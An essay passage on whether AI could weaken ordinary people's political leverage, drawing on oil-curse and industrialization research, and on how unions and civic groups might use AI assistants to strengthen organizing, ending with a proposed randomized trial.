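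The best reply to Haber and Menaldo is that foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or negotiated better terms. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before that change. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably by region.

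If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Some of that could reflect a general trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts.

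Money that frees a government from its taxpayers probably helps some autocracies last, and established democracies usually survive it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, which might replace several kinds of dependence on citizens at once, while oil replaces only one. With its oil money, Norway's government could manage with less tax from its citizens, but it still needed them to teach, nurse, police and fight.

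The history of nationalization also suggests that it matters whether governments or companies collect the profits from AI. If companies keep them, governments will still need other taxpayers. A heavy tax on AI could pay everyone an income, but it could also make governments less dependent on other taxpayers, as nationalizing oil did. That risk is a reason to settle who controls the money before it arrives, but not necessarily to leave it with the companies.

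Timor-Leste suggests, though one country can't prove it, that political organization can constrain a government that barely needs its citizens' taxes, even where the state didn't inherit strong institutions. The country became independent in 2002, after its oil was discovered. Withdrawals from its petroleum fund paid for an average of 85% of state spending between 2008 and 2022, yet it has held competitive elections and transferred power peacefully several times. Schmoll and Swenson (2023), in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*, attribute this to constructive help from abroad and to parties that believed in democracy and had wide popular support, none of which dominated the others.

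Guyana, a newer oil producer, shows how the same factors can weaken democracy. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame its recent democratic decline on winner-take-all elections, ethnic polarization and parties with little commitment to democracy, rather than on oil.

### Did factories give people power?

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, offers a historical version of the idea that people owe their political power to their usefulness. It argues that industrialization gave ordinary people unusual leverage. Factories brought many workers together in cities, where they could organize easily, and a strike could cost the owners a great deal. Governments also came to rely on mass armies and broad taxation. Galbraith's steelworkers fit this account well.

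*Industrialization and Democracy* finds evidence for this in data on manufacturing jobs in 145 countries between 1845 and 2015. The highly developed countries of the West and East Asia all became democracies when about a quarter of their workers were in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy. The link between industry and democracy remained after the analysis accounted for income and inequality. But "eventually" allows for a long delay, and industrializing countries were also changing in many other ways.

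Evidence about who took part in uprisings bears more directly on the proposed cause. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) recorded the social make-up of opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely than others to lead to democracy, and this result was very robust. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, illustrates the point with the uprisings of 2011. Tunisia's movement included organized labour and led to a peaceful transition to democracy, while Egypt's relied mainly on middle-class professionals. But organized labour could not make Tunisia's democracy permanent. The president suspended parliament in 2021.

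Workers do not always use their leverage to support democracy. *Contingent Democrats* (2000) argues that in countries that industrialized late, labour's support for democracy varied with conditions such as how much labour depended on the state. A union that gets its privileges from an autocrat may prefer that the autocrat stay in power.

Democracy has also survived the decline of manufacturing in some places. Manufacturing employed about 27% of American workers at its peak and now employs under 10%, according to CIPE's *Is Deindustrialization a Threat to Democracy?*. Americans still elect their governments. But most of those who left manufacturing, or never entered it, found other work that someone needed, so the American example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if people's work were no longer needed.

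AI could reduce the power of a strike long before it takes everyone's job. Suppose that a stoppage costs a company £1 million a day, the strikers can hold out for 60 days, and their demand would cost the company £20 million. If AI can keep a share *a* of production going, the company should give in only if

60 × (1 − a) > 20.

The strikers therefore lose once AI can do more than two-thirds of the work. If it can do 90%, the whole strike costs the company £6 million, which might win longer breaks but not the original demand.

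The remaining tasks could give a few people more leverage, though. If AI runs everything in a plant except the electrical repairs, 20 electricians may still be able to shut it down. According to Olson's theory, they would also organize more easily than 2,000 production workers would. But they would have no obvious reason to bargain for anyone else.

### What people might still have

People don't need a job to vote. Politicians court retired people because they vote, even though many no longer work. In Matthews, a data centre project failed despite the promise of half the city's budget, a small-scale version of oil money, because residents could vote the councillors out. Courts can also protect people whose labour nobody wants.

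Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but think they could mean less if politicians relied on AI systems for advice and for drafting and implementing laws. The example of retired people offers limited reassurance, because a government that mistreated them would also anger their working children. Still, oil-rich democracies have kept their elections meaningful, so votes would not necessarily lose their force once governments stopped depending on taxes from wages.

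People who own shares in AI companies, or land that a data centre needs, would have something to withhold too. Households with few savings would have much less to bargain with. But even for owners, wealth does not guarantee lasting power. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting in a strong position.

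Those who control AI may also remain divided. Companies could support rules that hurt their rivals, and competing politicians could offer the public something in return for its support, as Timor-Leste's parties had to. But competition also pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. Divisions help the public most when the rivals still need votes, customers or permission to build.

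Jobs may also change more slowly than AI's abilities. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' union figures, the United States had about 147 million employees in 2025, up from about 88 million in 1983. Employers still depend on human work, and the growth in union membership in 2025 suggests that workers can still organize. But national totals are weak evidence of bargaining power in a particular occupation. Once AI is a credible replacement for workers, an employer may be able to resist their demands for higher pay without dismissing anyone.

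A different objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might correct them. People respond to what they think a technology will do, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause a run on it, so the expectation of advanced AI could provoke major conflict before it arrives. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a modest example, though residents also had local reasons.

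That objection is a reason to think steady, unopposed decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to notice and resist, but worry that companies and governments will have growing incentives and resources to overcome them. Whether companies and governments can do so depends partly on how well people organize.

### Why timing matters

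Losing work and losing organization can each make the other more damaging. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that, even without full automation, AI could weaken citizens' leverage by replacing their labour, thinking and participation at the same time.

The model of the customers' pledge, put more generally, shows how the effects combine. A group can win a concession if

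s × L > C,

where L is what the other side would lose if everyone affected withheld their cooperation, s is the share of them who will actually act together, and C is again the cost of the concession. Replacing workers with AI reduces L. Civic delegation, if its critics are right, reduces s. Suppose that the concession costs 20, and that civic delegation cuts the share who will act together from 60% to 40%.

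| Loss if everyone withheld cooperation | Share who must act together | If 60% will act | If 40% will act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 20% | Group wins | Group wins |
| 40 | More than 50% | Group wins | Group loses |
| 15 | No share is enough | Group loses | Group loses |

*How organization and leverage combine, with invented figures.*

While people have plenty of leverage, weaker organization doesn't change the result, and they may not notice it. Weaker organization hurts them most when their leverage has fallen but not disappeared. If their leverage falls far enough, even a group that everyone joins can't win this concession, although it might win a smaller one.

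The model is too simple because the loss a group can impose on the other side need not rise in proportion to the group's size, as the 20 electricians show. Groups can also impose losses through votes, permits and lawsuits, not only by withholding labour. Residents who can refuse a data centre keep some leverage even if they lose their jobs, so it would take more than mass unemployment for citizens to lose all their leverage.

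Researchers could also test the two explanations, because they predict different outcomes. If lost labour leverage is the main problem, unions should win less in occupations where AI can do more of the work, even when their members remain active and loyal. If civic delegation is the main problem, associations whose members use AI assistants heavily should weaken, even where employers still need those members.

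If citizens' leverage is going to fall, they have more to gain by using it early. The oil research suggests that institutions established before oil money arrives can survive it, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. Such a tax would protect people better if voters also controlled how the government spent the revenue. Political action can start before people lose their jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that these debates extend beyond how to compensate workers after job losses.

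Organizations take years to build, so people who wait until they need one may be too late. They may get little warning from their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified scenario in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people are still essential for the rest, and then collapse before AI can do everything. These workers would have their best chance to bargain while their pay was still rising, when they would feel the least need to join a union.

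## Can AI assistance be arranged so that it builds organizations?

Workers who see no reason to look for a union may still ask an AI assistant about their contracts and managers. The assistant could only answer the question, or it could also tell them that someone at their workplace is a union rep. Unions, campaigners and researchers have proposed or begun trying several ways to make AI users more likely to join an organization.

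| Arrangement | Loss it is meant to prevent | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| A union or association runs its own assistant | People stop needing the group for advice, and the group comes to depend on an AI company | The organization |
| The assistant suggests a local group before acting alone | People with the same complaint never meet | AI companies, or organizations with their own assistants |
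| AI does the paperwork and people do the talking | Leaders lose time to administration, or lose practice at recruiting | Organizers |
| Members can prove how many they are | Officials stop trusting messages | The organization and the officials |
| Only people vote and set aims | Members stop working out together what they want | Members, through the group's rules |

*Five ways to arrange AI assistance so that it supports organizing.*

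### A union with its own chatbot

Advice about problems at work is one of the selective incentives that bring people into unions. In *How are unions using AI?*, the TUC Digital Lab raised the possibility that workers will see less value in joining once a phone can give them convincing, tailored advice, even if the advice is poor. The Lab also reports that Mike Clancy, leader of the union Prospect, has complained that misleading legal advice from AI is already damaging relations between employers and staff.

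Some unions are responding with their own assistants. The teachers' union NASUWT tried a chatbot that answers only from text the union has approved. Teachers tend to call at lunchtime or after school, so a chatbot that handles simple questions leaves advisers free for urgent ones.

A union's assistant can also draw on records that a general assistant lacks. Dillon (2026), in *AI on the Union Side*, describes how the largest branch of an American utility workers' union, with nearly 8,000 members, used AI to make years of grievance files searchable. The union can then find, for example, that discipline cases have risen sharply under one supervisor. Workers can ask ChatGPT about employment law, but they need the union to learn how their employer settled cases like theirs, so they still have a reason to belong.

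The questions workers ask a chatbot are useful to organizers. TWL Tech, a non-profit that builds software for unions, advertises chatbots that turn these questions into "organizing intelligence" (TWL Tech's *Technology for the Labor Movement*). If thirty people in one warehouse ask about unpaid breaks in the same week, an organizer knows where to call a meeting. But the workers might object if nobody had told them the union was studying their questions.

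Dillon gives no figures on recruitment or retention, and TWL Tech counts the workers its products have reached but not the members its partners have gained. TUC (2026) also reports only internal results from a programme to help nine education unions deal with AI. The unions agreed a joint public statement, and several appointed staff to lead on AI.

An organization can run a chatbot without controlling the model behind it. The civil service union PCS built a training tool on OpenAI's models, and Community, another British union, piloted AI and describes the pilot on Google's website (Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers*). A supplier can also be sold. NGP VAN has a near-monopoly on campaign software for American Democrats and progressives. After a private equity firm bought it in 2021, its new parent company laid off nearly 350 people and later tried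 to double its prices overnight, according to Groundwork (2026).

Groundwork is promoting an open-source alternative, so it has an interest in telling this story. It estimates that its software would cost $50 to $200 a month to run, and groups could leave at any time with their data. Powerbuilder (2026), another new tool for organizers, lets groups choose among seven AI providers and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. In June, it still needed groups to test it.

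### An assistant that suggests a meeting first

If a tenant asks an AI assistant to write an objection to the data centre, the assistant could mention that the residents' association meets on Thursday and that a neighbour has offered to explain the plans. It could still offer to write the letter.

Peter Levine has built a chatbot with a similar purpose. In *Civic Helpdesk*, he says it is unrealistic to teach millions of adults how to organize, so the chatbot drafts the agendas, budgets and recruitment messages that a new group needs. It runs on ChatGPT, with instructions to help groups raise money from their own members. Levine left out help with grant applications because he thinks grants make groups dependent. *New AI 'general secretary' to help workers organise into unions* describes another bot, backed by several British unions, that gives workers basic information and then directs them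 to human support.

The best evidence that a chatbot can direct people to other people comes from universities. *Let's Chat* (2022) reports an experiment in which messages from a simple chatbot led students on large courses to use support such as tutoring more often, and raised their grades. The result may not carry over to a meeting about the data centre, because most of the benefit of attending goes to other people, while tutoring mainly benefits the student who attends.

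People may also be more willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot than organizers expect. At a Harvard workshop, activists who had used one said that many people responded well even when they knew it was not human (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026, *AI for Democracy Movements*). The activists suspected that people liked feeling heard, though this effect could fade once every campaign has a chatbot.

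An invitation from someone the tenant knows might work better still. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes the lasting legacy of Barack Obama's 2008 campaign as online "relational organizing", the practice of asking supporters to recruit their friends. An assistant could similarly ask a member on the tenant's street to call.

AI companies have little reason to build assistants that encourage users to join organizations. Suppose 1,000 tenants use an assistant that only writes letters, and 1% of them go to a tenants' association meeting anyway. A version that suggests the meeting first gets 4% of its users to go, but 300 tenants are annoyed and switch to a rival that just writes the letter. Attendance rises from 10 to 31, because 28 of the remaining 700 users go and so do 3 of those who left. The association gains 21 people, while the company loses 300 users and gets nothing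 in return. A union that runs its own assistant has more reason to build one this way, since it gains the members.

If a large AI company steered people towards groups, it would gain a lot of political influence. It could send newcomers to associations that welcome data centres, or leave out those that oppose them, and users would struggle to notice. A public library could instead keep a list of every group that meets published criteria, and the assistant could show the nearest ones and let the user choose.

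Someone would still have to write the criteria, and neutral criteria would admit groups with narrow aims, such as a homeowners' association that exists to keep flats out of the neighbourhood. Levine's chatbot "can serve any cause", and Groundwork offers its software to groups of any political outlook. Tools that make organizing easier therefore help prejudiced or selfish groups as well as generous ones. They do most to correct the existing imbalance if tenants who have no association use them to start one, and least if they only make the homeowners more efficient.

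### Leaving the conversations to people

An AI assistant can take over much of a group's administration. A volunteer's guide, *Community organizers make AI do your dishes*, recommends connecting a $20-a-month chatbot to a group's email, files and calendar, and having it handle schedules, reminders and budgets.

Fair Count, an American voting-rights group, divides the work between people and AI more carefully. Its canvassers talk to residents on the doorstep, then record a 30- to 90-second memo. Claude analyses the memos and reports which issues people raised and whether they plan to vote, according to *Ai For Organizing & Campaigns Hackathon*. Anderson and Oso, in *Power, Not Panic*, write that this made Fair Count's work with voters "more predictive, more effective, and more human", but they give no figures. Both work on programmes that train organizers to use such technology.

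PCS used AI to give reps more practice at talking. Its tool plays a colleague who has not joined the union. The rep tries to recruit this colleague by text, then receives feedback based on the union's training course. PCS kept the course because reps also get to know each other there. All nine reps who tested the tool saw value in it, according to TUC Digital Lab's *Augmenting union education with AI*. The testers received a shopping voucher, and nobody measured whether they went on to recruit more members.

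If someone promises to bring five people to a training session and doesn't, Groundwork's software would remind the organizer to follow up. It would fill in the events and meetings in the organizer's weekly log, but the organizer would have to write what they learned, and a coach would reply. It would also rank organizers by measures such as how many leaders they have developed, which could tempt them to call people leaders too early.

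Giving the dull work to AI could cut off the supply of new organizers. Chenoweth and colleagues report a concern that people build skills by repeating routine tasks and often join organizations through them. The Sierra Club survey found no clear link between administrative work and skills, but it covered people who were already elected leaders. For a newcomer, putting together the newsletter may matter mainly because it gives them a reason to come back.

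Organizations may also spend the time AI saves on tasks other than conversations. In the 2024 American elections, most progressive organizations used AI to speed up their existing internal work, not to try new ways of working, according to Higher Ground Labs' *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report*. A group that wants to use the saved time for more conversations would have to schedule them.

### Proving how many members there are

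After cases like the CiviClick emails, a council might pay more attention to a count of supporters it can check. The association could give each paid-up member a digital credential for signing statements. The council's software would confirm that 180 different members living in the town had signed, without revealing their names.

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Tiago Peixoto suggests a broader version in which a shared ledger would record door knocks, donations and other contributions. People may be more willing to contribute if they can see that others are contributing, which would ease the collective action problem. The ledger could use zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a fact without disclosing the data behind it.

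Cryptography can't show that the association gave its credentials to real people, so an outside auditor would have to check. Membership doesn't prove agreement either, since many people joined the American Association of Retired Persons for the discounts. Having members sign each statement separately would help, unless they let their assistants sign everything. A strike ballot gives an employer better information, because members know that a vote to strike may cost them wages.

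Any membership list also puts its members at risk. Amazon has used AI to make a "unionization risk map" that tracks relationships between organizers at different sites, according to Waging Nonviolence (2026). In testimony to Congress, Steffens described software that combines data on subjects including the "presence of local union chapters". An organization's own records would be far more useful to a hostile employer than such data, since they may show who has influence over whom.

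Groundwork would require only a display name and one way to contact each person, and would hide organizers' notes from volunteers. But the notes on people's promises and leadership, which make the software useful, are also what an opponent would want. Encryption does not help if a court orders the group to hand over its records, or if a scam email tricks a staff member into revealing a password, which TUC Digital Lab describes as the most common form of attack. The surest protection is to record less, though organizers would then have less to follow up.

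Some tools are worth using despite surveillance. In the early 1960s, civil rights groups in the American South paid for special long-distance telephone lines so that activists could report violence without going through white switchboard operators, who often blocked or listened to their calls. The organizers knew the FBI was probably listening too. Peixoto thinks the lines were still valuable because the movement decided who could use them and how to share what it learned.

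### Keeping decisions with members

A residents' association could let an assistant explain the noise survey but let only members decide whether to accept the developer's offer. Participants in the Harvard workshop broadly agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy and values, but they disagreed about where to draw the line. A working group planned to publish a draft code of conduct in the summer of 2026.

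Members can also set such rules themselves. In January 2026, a technology group within the New York City branch of the Democratic Socialists of America voted 83% to 17% for a resolution against using generative AI for creative work (NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Creatives Before GenAI* (2026)).

A rule that only people may vote is hard to enforce when members vote from home, because nobody can tell whether a member has copied an assistant's recommendation. Requiring members to attend meetings would exclude shift workers. The association could instead let absent members give their vote to a neighbour, who would hear the discussion and have to explain the decision afterwards, as ISAIAH's leaders do.

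### Turning agreement into pressure

Many projects use AI to help large numbers of people discuss an issue and find common ground. Peixoto argues that people often agree already. Most Americans, for example, support background checks for all gun buyers, but Congress has not acted. *The Algorithmic Hand* therefore proposes linking large-scale discussion to collective action. Discussion would help people decide what to demand and why, and coordinated action would make it harder for politicians to refuse. Without the discussion, people could not tell who had chosen a campaign's targets, and the campaign would come close to manipulation.

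Besides the ledger, Peixoto imagines software that identifies good moments to act. It might notify supporters that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. Each call would then add an average of 0.003 percentage points. Someone who values the time a call takes at $1 would have to value the amendment's passage at more than $33,000 for the call to be in their self-interest. A precise forecast could therefore discourage individual callers, though it would help an organizer decide where to send fifty volunteers.

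Another tool would look for unlikely allies, such as food-justice campaigners and environmentalists who both want to change farm subsidies. It would suggest a joint campaign and terms for ending it. Finding a shared goal is easier than getting the groups to trust each other.

Peixoto calls the tools speculative and says none exists at scale. Opponents with more money could build them first, and the British government already has software that predicts how members of parliament will react to a policy. If software told people when and where to act, the result could be "mobilization without movement-building", bursts of activity that leave no lasting organization. Peixoto therefore proposes that the tools identify opportunities, leave tactics to organizers, and be under cooperative or public control.

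Peixoto also expects the tools to be most useful to movements that already exist, and admits that reformers, himself included, find it easier to design systems than to build movements. The companies and institutions that could pay for large-scale discussion also have little reason to fund it on subjects that threaten them.

### Should organizers use AI at all?

Anderson and Oso argue that organizers who refuse to use AI leave it to their opponents. They cite a poll of political consultants in which conservative campaigns used it more consistently and confidently. Employers' AI systems may also be able to detect union activity early, and UNU's *Trade Unions Must Fight AI Fire With AI Fire* gives this as a reason for unions to adopt their own digital tools.

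Opponents object to how companies make and use AI. The New York resolution argues that image and text generators transfer wealth from artists to technology billionaires. A union that uses AI carelessly could undermine its demands on employers, and an association fighting a data centre might look foolish if a chatbot wrote its leaflets. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found that such organizations limited or rejected AI where it conflicted with their mission or their control over their data.

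Evidence on how the public reacts is mixed. Chenoweth and colleagues point to the anger over AI-made advertisements for McDonald's and Coca-Cola, while Higher Ground Labs, which promotes campaign technology, found no backlash in its experiments with political advertisements.

Neither side has much evidence about how AI affects an organization's strength. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (2025) reviewed 65 documents and found the studies too different to combine. It called for research on small organizations and for studies that follow them over time. Chenoweth and colleagues planned to evaluate promising tools in late 2026.

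### A year-long trial

A union or campaign with many local branches could test whether assistants replace organizing or help it. Researchers would take supporters who had signed a petition but never come to a meeting, and randomly assign them to three groups for a year. The first group would get an assistant that writes to officials for them, the second would get one that introduces them to a member of the nearest branch and tells them when the branch meets, and the third would get no assistant. The branches would record who attended, who was paying dues after a year and who had taken on a leadership role. These records would be more reliable than a survey, which the keenest people are most likely to answer.

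The trial would have to be large, because few petition-signers join anything. J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA* describes a randomized study of 21,000 people that tested whether climate advocates recruit others, so the scale is realistic. If each group had 7,000 people, and 2% of those without an assistant were paying dues after a year, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 2.7% or a fall to about 1.4%. If only 0.2% of people normally become leaders, that share would have to more than double for the trial to detect the change reliably.

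People in the third group could still use their own assistants. If one in three of them used one to write to officials, the measured effect of the first assistant would shrink by a third, and the trial would need more than twice as many people to detect it. Neighbours may also recruit each other, so researchers should assign whole households or streets to the same group. A fourth group, whose assistant sends the letter and then suggests the meeting, would show whether people have to give up the convenience to get the benefit.

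If people whose assistant acts alone pay dues less often than people with no assistant, easy action is replacing organizing. If the two groups pay dues equally often, but more people join when the assistant introduces them to a branch, then assistants that act alone are missing a chance to recruit members but not driving them away.
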